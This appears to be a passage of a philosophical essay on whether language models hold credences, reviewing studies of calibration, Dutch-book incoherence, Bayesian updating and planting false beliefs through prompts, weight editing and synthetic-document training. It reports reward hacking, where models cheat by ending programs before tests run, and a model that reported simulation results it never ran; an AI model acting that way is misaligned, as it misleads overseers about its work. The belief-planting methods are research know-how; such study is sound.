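Researchers could separate credence from readiness to answer by changing the penalty for a mistake. Suppose a model gains 1 point for a right answer, loses some points for a wrong one and scores nothing if it declines. With a credence of 0.8, its expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points if the penalty is 1 point, and 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point if the penalty is 9. The model should answer in the first case and decline in the second, but its credence should be 0.8 in both. An internal state therefore behaves like a credence if it stays the same while the model's decisions change, and is tracking readiness if it falls as the penalty rises.

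The state should also respond to evidence about the claim. The text of a prompt seems a good candidate for such evidence, though Hofweber and colleagues doubted in 2024 that anything counts as evidence for a language model, since it has no perception. When Sarfati and colleagues removed a news article from EF-8B's prompt or added a fabricated one, their probe's output moved in the same direction as the stated forecast 84% of the time. But the model accepted the fabricated article and cited it openly in 81% of cases, so it doesn't seem to weigh evidence by its quality. A state that moved a lot after a reliable report and hardly at all after a dubious one would be better evidence for a credence.

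Models may also base their confidence on their own working, but the evidence is mixed. Kale asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before and after they attempted mathematics problems. Their average calibration error fell from 0.29 to 0.21 and their AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.77, so their later confidence seems to have reflected information gained from the attempt. In the forecasting study, by contrast, a larger version of EF-8B stated nearly the same confidence whether or not it had reasoned first.

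The most direct test would combine Keeling and Street's three methods. Researchers could find a state that seems to encode a credence of 0.8 that Fincher directed the film, and change it to the value it takes when the evidence supports only 0.6. If the state is a credence that all three methods measure, then after correction for temperature and overconfidence, the stated percentage, the share of answers that name Fincher and the probability of "True" should all fall by about the same amount. The model should also become more confident that someone else directed the film, which would not be explained by the model becoming less willing to answer in general.

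## Whether a model's bets and probability judgements fit together

A person who is 80% confident of rain should give that figure if asked, take an umbrella, and accept an even-money bet on rain. If one state produces all three responses, an observer who has seen two can predict the third. Calibration tests usually include only one question about each claim, so they can't show whether a model's responses fit together in this way.

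Two studies from September 2026 asked language models many related questions, and their results seem to conflict. In one, a single number per case predicted most of what strong models said and recommended about it. In the other, all 15 models stated probabilities that a bettor could use to guarantee a profit.

### One number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder tested nine models on three tasks, with 500 cases per task. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment would have the higher average result.

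Each case came with 16 separate prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, for example as a number or on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient, and 12 of these formed matched sets of three. One prompt in a set might tell the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%. Another would treat a missed case as four times as bad as a needless screening. The last would offer a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. If the model's credence that the patient has the disease is *c*, the bet's expected gain is 4*c* − (1 − *c*) = 5*c* − 1 points, which is positive when *c* is above 0.2. That weighting of the two errors gives the same cut-off, so a consistent model should make the same decision in all three.

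Smolin and Wilder then fitted a latent-variable model, which explains visible answers by a quantity that nobody observes. Theirs gives each case a number *z* between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the language model's degree of belief. For each yes-or-no prompt,

odds of answering "yes" = *A* × (*z* / (1 − *z*))^*B*

The constants *A* and *B* can differ between prompts but not between cases. If *A* is 16 and *B* is 2, the language model answers "yes" 16% of the time when *z* is 0.1, 50% when *z* is 0.2, and 94% when *z* is 0.5. The model's stated probabilities must average *z*, which fixes the scale.

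*B* must be positive, so a higher *z* always makes "yes" more likely. Without such a restriction, the exercise would show nothing, because a single number can encode any set of answers. For example, the digits of 0.1011001110001 could record 13 unrelated decisions. If the probability of "yes" has to rise with *z*, one number can predict all the choices only if they move together.

To test the predictions, Smolin and Wilder set aside some cases. They inferred *z* for each of these from the three likelihood answers and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. Their main measure was concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions rank in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. Predictions for strong models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and those for weak models scored much lower. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one did not improve the predictions, as it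 should have if the answers also depended on a separate tendency that varied from case to case, such as a readiness to say "yes".

Smolin and Wilder also fitted the constants on two of the three framings (thresholds, costs and bets) and predicted decisions in the third, then did the same with the three kinds of case. The predictions stayed highly accurate for the strongest models. Predicting these decisions is harder than ordinary statistical prediction because the observer has never seen the model respond to that sort of prompt.

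Weak models did worse, partly because of framing effects. In every framing, they became more likely to answer "yes" as *z* rose, but the value of *z* at which they switched depended on the framing and was often higher for a bet than for an equivalent instruction about costs. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models have degrees of belief without holding them as probabilities. They also mention a simpler explanation, which the evidence doesn't rule out, that a model may be averse to risk when a prompt describes a choice as a bet.

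The models wrote out their reasoning before each answer, and this reasoning affected their probabilities. For Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, Smolin and Wilder sampled five pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases in each domain, then five stated probabilities after each piece. About half the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. So at least in these two models, the stated probability that predicts behaviour depends partly on the current conversation, which matters for deciding which entity holds the credence.

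### A sure profit from three forecasts

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models how likely a stock's next daily return was to fall in various ranges. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. Bruno de Finetti proved that someone who will buy or sell bets at their stated probabilities can lose to a Dutch book if and only if those probabilities are incoherent.

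In one particularly incoherent set of answers, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a stock return between −1 and 0 and 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, measured in standard deviations of the stock's recent returns. Because these ranges don't overlap, the probability of a return between −1 and 1 should have been 0.7833, but the model gave 0.8167. Suppose a ticket on each range pays 1 if the return falls there and is priced at the model's probability. A bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each of the two narrower ranges and sells a third of a ticket on the wider one gains about 0.011 whatever the return.

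| Trade | Paid or received now | Payoff if the return is from −1 to 0 | Payoff if it is from 0 to 1 | Payoff otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy on −1 to 0 | −0.1333 | +0.3333 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy on 0 to 1 | −0.1278 | 0 | +0.3333 | 0 |
| Sell on −1 to 1 | +0.2722 | −0.3333 | −0.3333 | 0 |
| Total | +0.0111 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bettor makes a profit of 0.0111 in every case. Coherent forecasts would have prevented this. If the prices all come from one probability distribution, every bet, and so every combination of bets, has an expected gain of zero under that distribution. A combination with an expected gain of zero can't make a profit in every outcome.

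The other half of the theorem has a geometric explanation. If we plot the three forecasts as a point in space, the coherent points all lie on a flat surface where the first two numbers add up to the third. The model's point lies off that surface, and moving it back means raising the first two numbers and lowering the third. The bettor therefore buys bets on the first two events and sells bets on the third. The same reasoning works for any finite set of events, though the region of coherent points is then more complicated.

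Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence by the largest guaranteed profit from bets with total stakes of 1. This profit also equals the smallest correction that would make the forecasts coherent. In the example, moving each of the three numbers by 0.0111 is enough, and any correction must move at least one of them at least that far.

Each model answered 14 questions about each of 100 combinations of stock and date, with every question in a separate conversation. The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. Still, the more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

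Irrelevant remarks made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent, in some cases by a factor of about ten. Andrews and Sarkar added notes from the person requesting the forecast, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way". Most of these notes raised the profit. The largest increases came from a note that expressed optimism and one in which the requester admitted knowing little about forecasting but reported a gut feeling of about 70%. Chance doesn't explain the model's incoherence, because 95% of its answers to the original questions were identical in all five repetitions.

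Researchers had found such failures earlier. Gregor Betz and Kyle Richardson (2023) measured how closely language models followed the rules of probability and explored ways to improve this. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models often broke the rules in the same systematic ways as people. Newer systems still break them. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, studied Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with a probability instead of text. When exactly one of three labels had to apply, Jev's probabilities for the three added up to 1.14 on average instead of 1.

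### How both results can hold

Both studies tested GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. In Smolin and Wilder's tests, Terra followed the instructed thresholds closely. In Andrews and Sarkar's tests, the average profit from Dutch books was lowest against GPT-OSS-120B, so it was at least as high against Terra. The same model can therefore behave as if it had one degree of belief about each case and still be open to a Dutch book.

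This is possible because the studies tested different relations. Smolin and Wilder asked many questions about one event, such as a particular patient having kidney disease. They didn't ask how likely the patient was to not have kidney disease, or to have either kidney disease or diabetes. Andrews and Sarkar asked the same kind of question about many related events. A model could have a stable number for each event and use it in every decision about that event, even if the numbers for different events together broke the rules of probability.

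Concordance also doesn't detect errors that leave the order of the probabilities unchanged. Suppose a gut feeling of 70% in the prompt moves each of a model's probabilities a tenth of the way towards 0.7. An event with a probability of 0.2 moves to 0.25, and its complement moves from 0.8 to 0.79. They now add up to 1.04, which allows a Dutch book. But the concordance stays the same because the ranking hasn't changed.

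Much of the incoherence comes from asking the questions in separate conversations. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions at once, the guaranteed profit fell almost to zero. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar contrast with questions about future events, such as whether a film would score at least 95% on a review site. Across separate conversations, three models were open to Dutch books in more than half of the scenarios for almost every rule tested. Within one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemma 4 31B failed in only one of 30 scenarios.

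Filbry and colleagues suggest that models can apply the rules of probability but lack a persistent representation that separate conversations could share. The good results within one chat are still weak evidence of coherent credences, because the model can see its earlier answers. Someone who has just written 0.40 and 0.38 can add them to get 0.78 for the union without having any opinion about the stock. A realist would still need to find a state that guides all the answers before the model has written any of them.

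### Reports and actions

A model's stated probability might also leave out information that affects its decisions. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models medical cases. In one conversation they asked the model how likely a condition was, and in another they asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

Their main test is whether a model's decision carries information about the patient's condition that its stated probability does not. Suppose a model states a 30% probability of a condition for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them have it. The model diagnoses the condition in 20 patients, of whom 12 have it, while 18 of the other 80 do. The stated probability is perfectly calibrated, but the condition is present in 60% of the patients the model diagnosed and only 22.5% of the others. Something that carries information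 about the condition therefore influenced the diagnoses without affecting the stated probability.

All the models failed this test in all four medical settings, though the failures were small for the stronger models. Using the diagnosis as well as the stated probability to predict who had the condition reduced the error by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Smolin and Wilder ran a similar test on the number they inferred from all 16 answers, and for strong models the decisions added little information to that number. A state that guides decisions may therefore be better measured by many answers than by one report, although Smolin and Wilder also found that in the best models the report alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance.

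Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the models' choices moved in a consistent direction as their stated probabilities rose. They clearly did in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and medical setting. In another six, the results were compatible with a weaker version of the requirement, and in one they contradicted it.

The same study reproduced the contrast between Smolin and Wilder's results and Andrews and Sarkar's. The researchers asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition, then for its probability given each possible value of a further fact, such as whether the patient smokes. If half of patients like this one smoke, and a model gives smokers a probability of 0.5 and non-smokers 0.2, it should give a patient who may or may not smoke 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35. The models' answers often departed from this rule by much more than those of a simple statistical baseline.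 Models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one.

### Updating on new evidence

Filbry and colleagues used invented proteins to test how models update their probabilities. They gave each model a prior for eight classes of protein and the exact probability of each experimental result for each class. The models' posteriors soon diverged from the correct ones when the models answered without step-by-step reasoning. When recent models reasoned step by step, they came close to the exact answer after every experiment, and their remaining errors were mostly slips in arithmetic. A harder version required a computer simulation, which Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified. It nearly matched the correct posterior when it could run code, but when it couldn't, it sometimes reported results from simulations it had not run.

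These experiments, which use made-up proteins, test calculation more than belief. A student can work out a posterior from the numbers in a textbook exercise without having any opinion about the subject. The other task, a game of Twenty Questions about animals, is more informative because the probabilities come from the model. If a model starts with equal credences in otter and dog, and rates two answers as 0.9 and 0.8 likely for an otter but 0.6 and 0.4 likely for a dog, then after both answers it should consider the otter 0.72 / 0.24 = 3 times as likely. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent with its own ratings for up to ten questions.

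In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for a model to take in evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb, which often led to better results on later tasks. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong. An example shows how a rule of thumb could then do better than Bayes' rule. Suppose the odds that Fincher directed *Fight Club* are 3 to 1, and by a model's estimate a certain magazine article is 16 times as likely to exist if he did. Bayes' rule gives odds of 48 to 1, or a credence of 0.98. If the article is really only four times as likely, the correct credence is 0.92, and a model that updates less than its own estimate requires could reach that figure by luck or through training.

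This makes it difficult to identify the model's credences. If its stated estimate of the evidence disagrees with its response to that evidence, at least one of them doesn't express the credence that guides its behaviour. The better results suggest that the response may be the more reliable indicator.

An incorrect prior is a different kind of fault from incoherence, because coherence allows any prior. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) attributes models' errors about biased coins mainly to poor priors and finds that the models broadly follow Bayesian updates from those priors. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) finds that larger pretrained models update more consistently with Bayes' theorem than smaller ones.

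Coherence also restricts how a system can expect its credences to change. If it expects new evidence to move its credence to either 0.9 or 0.3, with equal probability, its credence now should be 0.6. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) shows that a system that breaks this rule is open to a Dutch book made of bets at different times. *From Drift to Coherence* found that language models break the rule at first. Their answers to multiple-choice questions drifted under repeated resampling before settling into a coherent distribution.

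### The case for interpretationism

Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that language models have beliefs. Interpretationists think that once the results are accepted, there is no further question about whether the models have beliefs. Interpretationism is most persuasive in cases like this one, where a simple hypothesis about belief predicts a wide range of behaviour.

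Dennett's version begins with the intentional stance. We can predict a falling stone from the laws of physics, and an alarm clock from what its makers designed it to do. To predict a chess player, it is much easier to assume the player is rational, work out what they should believe and want, and expect them to act accordingly. In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett argued that such predictions can pick out something objective. On his account, a pattern is real if it allows a description shorter than a list of every detail, even if the description contains some errors. For example, black and white stripes are a real pattern in a picture even if the picture also has some stray dots.

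In Smolin and Wilder's results, a complete record of one model's behaviour on 500 patients contains 8,000 answers. The latent-variable model replaces this record with 500 numbers and a few dozen constants, and for strong models it still gets most of the behaviour right. This pattern exists whether or not anyone believes in it. Someone who calculated every activation in the network could predict each answer, but would have no general explanation of why prompts about thresholds, costs and bets lead to the same decision.

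Interpretationists can deny that a lectern stays put because of its beliefs, since inertia already predicts everything it does and adding beliefs would only make the description longer. A language model has billions of weights, so describing its behaviour with one credence per case is much shorter than describing it with the weights.

Goldstein and Lederman (2025) apply the view to ChatGPT. On their definition, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, note that such a view doesn't require a separate internal state for each belief, only the right pattern in the system's behaviour as a whole.

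The definition assumes a rational system, but "well enough" allows for some error, so a Dutch book does not by itself refute this argument. Andrews and Sarkar's measure shows how large the error is. For GPT-OSS-120B, a coherent set of credences lies, on average, within 0.002 of every probability the model stated about a stock, so an interpreter who ascribes those credences loses almost no accuracy. For Mistral Small 3.2, even the best coherent set differs from some stated probability by about 0.2 on average, which makes it a poor description. How well coherent credences describe a model is therefore a matter of degree, as interpretationists would expect.

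### From preferences to credences

Interpretationism also has a mathematical foundation in representation theorems, which derive credences from choices. Suppose an urn contains 75 red balls and 25 white ones. A person doesn't care whether they win a prize if Fincher directed *Fight Club* or win the same prize if they draw a red ball. If *c* is their credence about Fincher, and *W* and *L* are the values they place on winning and losing, then

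*c* × *W* + (1 − *c*) × *L* = 0.75 × *W* + 0.25 × *L*

so *c* must be 0.75, provided they prefer winning to losing. We don't need to know how much they want the prize.

Frank Ramsey outlined a general method of this kind in 1926, and Leonard Savage proved a full theorem in 1954. Savage's conditions concern only preferences. For example, a person who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C, and if two options have the same result when it rains, the choice between them must not depend on what that result is. Anyone who meets all the conditions chooses as if they had coherent credences and were maximising expected value. The theorem yields a single set of credences as long as the value of a prize doesn't depend on which events occur.

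Yamin and colleagues proved a similar result for models whose goals are unknown and whose choices are partly random. If a model's decisions carry no information beyond its stated probabilities, and its choices change with those probabilities in the right way, then some nearly rational agent with exactly those credences would behave the same way. The converse also holds, so these two tests cover everything that such reports and decisions can reveal. The researchers note that passing the tests fails to refute the report but doesn't prove that the model holds the belief, and that a sophisticated deceiver could pass.

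### Look-up tables, rival credences and hidden causes

In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length. It would converse as well as a person, but Block concluded that it has no intelligence because it only looks up its replies. A similar table could pass Smolin and Wilder's tests if it stored a copy of a strong model's 8,000 answers about kidney patients. The pattern in the copied answers would be just as simple as the pattern in the originals.

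One reply is that such a table fails on any case it doesn't contain, while the model can handle new cases. A table that covered every case would be impossibly large. A Werewolf transcript of only 100 words, with ten possible words at each position, could take 10^100 forms, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any real system that handles new transcripts well must use a more compact method. This is a good reason to think that language models are not look-up tables, but it does not answer the objection to interpretationism as a definition of belief. If the impossible table would have the right behaviour but no beliefs, then having beliefs requires more than the right behaviour.

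Some interpretationists accept that the table would have beliefs. Others add a condition about how the system produces its behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein combine internal representations with dispositions to act, which excludes the table but still treats behaviour as essential. I think this is the better option, because the main reason to ascribe beliefs was to explain how a system copes with new cases.

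Another objection is that many sets of credences may fit the same behaviour. Suppose a model gives a patient odds of 1 to 4 of having kidney disease and treats a missed case as 6 times as bad as a needless screening. It should screen the patient, because 1/4 × 6 = 1.5, which is more than 1. A second model that halves the odds for every patient and treats a missed case as 12 times as bad would make all the same screening decisions. The philosopher Lyle Zynda (2000) showed that a person who maximises expected utility with credences from 0 to 1 can also be described as having degrees of belief from 1 to 10 that break the rules of probability and guide choices by a different formula.

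Interpretationists can reply that they should prefer the simplest description of all the behaviour, including the model's statements. Smolin and Wilder's prompts specified how bad each outcome would be, and their models also stated probabilities. To defend the lower odds, someone would have to say that the model exaggerates each probability it states and also misjudges how bad every outcome is by exactly the amount needed to hide this. The reply works well for the strongest models, which follow the instructed thresholds closely, but it is weaker for models whose thresholds shift between framings. For those models, an interpretationist may be able to attribute only what all the good interpretations share, for example that the model considers one patient more likely to be ill than another.

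Realists also object that interpretationists ignore the causes of behaviour. Two systems could make the same choices, one because of its confidence in a claim and the other because of its readiness to commit to an answer. An interpretationist can count responses to interventions as behaviour too. If raising a supposed credence from 0.2 to 0.6 changed the model's stated probability, screening decisions and bets together, the belief hypothesis would have predicted new behaviour. But a pattern that survives such interventions depends on a particular internal state, which is what the realist wanted to establish. Realists and interpretationists would then agree about most actual networks and disagree mainly about cases like Block's table.

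### Whether human incoherence lowers the bar

People are incoherent too. In a classic finding, they often judge a conjunction of two claims to be more likely than one of the claims alone. So a single Dutch book doesn't prove that a model has no credences. But human incoherence is no reason to think that a model has them, and the comparison with people applies only to the kinds of error that people also make.

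Some of these errors resemble human ones. Support theory, a psychological account of probability judgement, predicts that people's probabilities for three or more mutually exclusive possibilities that cover every case will add up to more than 1. Jev's total of 1.14 fits this prediction. But support theory also predicts that people's probabilities for a claim and its negation will add up to about 1. When Li, He and Li read the token probabilities of another model, Qwen3.8-27B, the totals for a statement and its negation differed from 1 by an average of 0.29. By this method, the model answered "no" to both in 196 of 480 pairs. When the model stated its probabilities in words, the average difference was 0.12. The comparison with people therefore gives little support to treating the token probabilities as credences, and somewhat more to treating the stated probabilities that way.

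The evidence on how models update is also mixed. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compared how people and models judged whether a man or a woman was the doctor rather than the nurse, before and after learning who had performed an operation. Both groups updated in a roughly Bayesian way, but the order of the questions affected the models' answers more than people's. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) reports that step-by-step reasoning made models accumulate evidence much as people do, although they remained worse than people at choosing what information to gather.

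People do not always treat their credences as complete summaries of their evidence, either. Kang, Agranov and colleagues (2026) gave people a series of updating tasks, then asked whether they would rather rely on their current posterior or look again at the earlier evidence when new information arrived. Most (68%) preferred to look again, especially when they lacked confidence in their posterior. So it would be unreasonable to deny that a model has a credence merely because its decisions use information that its stated percentage leaves out.

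A better standard would be how much the incoherence affects what a system does. Reason and colleagues call a system action coherent if removing its incoherence would leave its choice unchanged. We can apply a similar idea to the stock forecasts. The model's probability of a return between −1 and 1 is 0.7833 if we add its forecasts for the two parts of that range (0.4000 and 0.3833), and 0.8167 if we ask directly. Someone who will act if the probability is above 0.5 should act whichever figure they use, so for that decision a credence of about 0.8 describes the model well. If the threshold is exactly 0.8, the decision depends on which figure they use, and we can't tell from the model's answers which one is its credence.

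## Models trained to accept invented facts

When a chatbot makes a false claim, researchers usually can't tell whether it has a false belief or has only picked up a common phrase. If they train a model on a falsehood they invented, they know which belief they tried to produce and that it is false, and they can compare it with what the model already knew.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one claim at a time. The most plausible claims concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as a failed uprising in Syria in December 2024. Others misreported slightly earlier events or were technical falsehoods, such as the claim that children dream only in black and white until age three or four. The nine least plausible contradicted basic knowledge. One was that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the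 square, and another was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F.

### Three ways to plant a claim

For each claim, the researchers prepared a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true. The cake description also included advice to use frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract. They then tried three methods of getting the model to accept each claim.

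The simplest method was a system prompt, a block of instructions placed before the conversation, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. Claude, a model from Anthropic, wrote 20 prompts designed to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the one that worked best.

The second method edits the weights directly. Kevin Meng and colleagues developed an influential version in 2022, which treats part of a layer as a look-up system. A vector *k* encodes the subject, such as the temperature for baking cakes. Multiplying it by a matrix of weights *W* produces a vector that encodes the answer, "350°F". The editor looks for a change Δ to the matrix that produces the new answer instead:

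(*W* + Δ) × *k* = vector for "450°F"

Slocum and colleagues used a later method, AlphaEdit, which also requires Δ to have no effect on vectors collected from 20,000 Wikipedia passages. Suppose each vector contained only two numbers, every Wikipedia vector was a multiple of (1, 0), and the cake vector was (1, 1). A change that acts only on the second number would alter the answer about cakes without affecting the results for the Wikipedia vectors.

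Researchers had mostly tested edited models on direct recall and simple logical consequences. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) notes that edited memories are often unstable and may fail to generalise or may revert to what the model learned in pretraining.

The third method is further training on synthetic documents. A language model wrote 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other texts, each about 500 tokens long, as if bakers used 450°F. Slocum and colleagues mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama to predict the text, as in pretraining. Each synthetic document began with a marker, which made Llama less likely to bring up cakes in unrelated conversations.

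### Distant reasoning

A model that had only learned to repeat "450°F" would do badly on questions that don't mention the temperature for baking cakes. The researchers therefore asked for code for a smart oven, advice on heat safety in commercial bakeries, and an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Maintenance spending depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. Another language model classified each answer as consistent with the false claim or with the truth, and discarded ambiguous answers.

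Prompted models and models trained on documents used most of the planted claims in all three kinds of task, but used the least plausible ones less often. Edited models mostly failed to use the claims. One likely reason is that an edit changes the answer to one pattern of activations, which a question about maintenance budgets may never produce. Slocum and colleagues also found it hard to break a detailed story into single-sentence edits. Short sentences left out the context that connected them, and long ones linked the new answer to irrelevant wording.

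These tests may overstate how much the claims affect a model's reasoning. In one published example, researchers planted the claim that traders unconsciously favour prices that match Fibonacci ratios, then asked for the yearly tuition revenue of graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance. The model trained on documents mentioned the Fibonacci research as a reason for demand, but it calculated its main figure of about $61 million by multiplying 14 programmes by 68 students by $64,350, without visibly using the claim. Training on documents also makes models mention the planted topic more often in general, so a judge may sometimes be counting mentions instead of uses. A better test would check whether the estimate itself changes. For example, a model that accepts that bakery ovens run 100 degrees hotter should change its estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget.

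*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that fine-tuning on synthetic documents shifted the sentiment of models' answers to direct questions, but not their behaviour on downstream tasks or loosely related questions.

### Challenge and self-scrutiny

The methods differed most clearly when the researchers challenged the false claims they had planted in the models. In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state constitution. The researchers had planted the claim that it passed by 52% to 48%. They told each model, "You were just finetuned on something false", and asked it to answer from common sense. The model trained on documents still answered that the amendment had passed, while the prompted and edited models answered that it had failed.

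The researchers also showed the first two models a text containing the false result and asked what was wrong with it. The prompted model identified the error and added that 59% had voted against the amendment. The model trained on documents raised a minor objection about whether a court was still blocking a six-week abortion ban, then repeated that the amendment had passed. It also defended the result throughout a four-turn debate with another model, while the prompted model eventually conceded that its story was inconsistent.

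Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues trained a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, on six of the false claims and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. It switched sides during its reasoning at most about 10% of the time in every group of claims. In one case it noted that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F.

Models' acceptance of the least plausible claims was more fragile. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. It is hard to describe this model as simply believing or disbelieving the law, although a person can be inconsistent in the same way.

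Robustness is also an imperfect mark of belief, because a reasonable believer gives up a false claim when the evidence against it is good. Models trained on documents containing a planted claim often abandoned it when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. But a search result supporting the claim moved the original model, which had not been trained on those documents, about as far in the other direction. Models seem to defer heavily to apparently authoritative sources, whether those sources are right or wrong, so abandoning the claim may not have been a sensible response to evidence.

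### Activations

The researchers then applied truth probes they had trained on ordinary true and false statements. They counted a success only if the probe classified the planted claim as true and the fact it replaced as false. Prompting and training on documents each succeeded for most claims outside the least plausible group.

Slocum and colleagues take a high error rate in these probes to suggest that the model genuinely believes the planted claims. But the probes also made errors on prompted models, which dropped the same claims when challenged, and this counts against that interpretation. The probes therefore seem to detect what a model is treating as true in the current conversation, and a model can treat something as true without believing it.

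A stricter test used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, in which the researchers planted 20 false and 20 true claims. They trained probes to separate the false claims from true ones, then tested each probe on a claim it had not seen. Because the true claims had been planted the same way, the probes could not succeed just by detecting which claims came from synthetic documents. The probes identified most of the planted false claims, but missed all of those about events after the original training data ended and three of the five about slightly earlier events.

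A probe may flag an invented claim for reasons other than the model's disbelief. One probe relied partly on features that distinguish normal things from surprising ones, and the synthetic documents contained far more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does.

### Error or a habit of speech

A model's habit of producing the sentence "Cakes bake at 450°F" is neither accurate nor inaccurate. To show that the model is mistaken, researchers need evidence that it does more than produce such sentences.

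The best such evidence comes from a comparison with pretence. Slocum and colleagues told an unmodified model to pretend that a false claim was true, and it gave the false answer to direct questions, just as the trained models did. But it maintained the claim much less reliably when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. In scenarios where a false answer would cause real harm, it gave up many claims that the trained models kept. So two different states can produce the same answer, and other behaviour can reveal the difference. Training can also produce pretence that does not last. When the researchers trained a model on conversations in which it was instructed to pretend, it stopped asserting the claim once they removed those instructions.

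It is less obvious that the trained state is about cakes. On a theory that ties content to function, the state's content depends on what it did that led training to preserve it. It helped the model predict 40,000 documents in which "450°F" was the correct prediction, so it may accurately represent what those documents contain. But that would not explain why the model uses their temperature in code for a real oven, or why it classifies the original fact as false. The planted figure seems to have replaced the old one, which the model used to answer questions about baking. If it now has the same function, it falsely represents how bakers bake cakes.

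Instrumentalists can reply that training installed a wider set of verbal habits. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* similarly holds that language models have belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs. Some of the evidence fits this view. When Slocum and colleagues replaced their varied documents with paraphrases of a single description, models still answered direct questions as intended but did worse on distantly related ones. If the breadth of the behaviour depends on the breadth of the training, the model may have learned many separate responses. The model that used the false law of gravity in one setting and rejected it in another also seems to have had separate habits.

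Other results are harder to explain as separate habits. The documents were all in English, but the models gave the planted answers equally often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. A shared state would explain why the answers changed together. Researchers could test this directly with an intervention like the ones on Othello boards. If they pushed the activations for "450°F" back towards "350°F", and the recipes, code and budgets all changed to match, separate habits would be a poor explanation.

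Jose and Stastny (2026) found in *Shallow Beliefs* that a planted belief did not play a particular role. They studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating, for example by ending a program before any test can run. Models that learn to cheat often start behaving badly in unrelated situations. Telling a model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case can prevent the wider bad behavior, presumably because the model then no longer associates cheating with being malicious.

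Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection by giving a model a belief. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that described cheating as a way to help developers find flaws. The model endorsed this view, applied it in related contexts and defended it in debate. After it learned to cheat, however, its scores for bad behaviour ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never seen the documents. Models given the same message as an instruction scored about as low as models that had never learned to cheat.

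Documents did shape later learning when they didn't have to overcome an existing association. After Jose and Stastny trained a model on documents describing cheaters as people who judge actions by their consequences, learning to cheat made the model's moral reasoning more consequentialist. So planted associations can affect how a model learns as well as what it says, but passing tests of generality and robustness does not guarantee that they will. The result is weaker evidence about ordinary factual beliefs, because "cheating is acceptable" is partly a value judgement and the experiment covers one model and one set of tasks. It also concerns how further training changes the weights, which might not depend on a model's beliefs in the way its reasoning does.

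### Depth and degree of confidence

Depth comes in degrees, since a claim can spread to only some tasks or survive only some challenges. But depth is different from credence. Someone who has tossed a coin thousands of times may be 0.5 confident that it will land heads next time, and almost no argument would change that. Someone else may be 0.99 confident of a rumour and drop it at the first objection.

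Slocum and colleagues mostly measured how often a model's answers fitted the planted claim. A model whose answers fit it 32 times out of 40 scores 80%, but it may have been fully confident each time and answered differently to different questions. They also found that the probability the original model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions predicted how well planting would work, with an R² near 0.6 on most measures. Bayesian updating would produce this kind of pattern, since evidence that multiplies the odds by 1,000 raises a credence of 0.5 to 0.999 but a credence of one in a million only to about 0.001.

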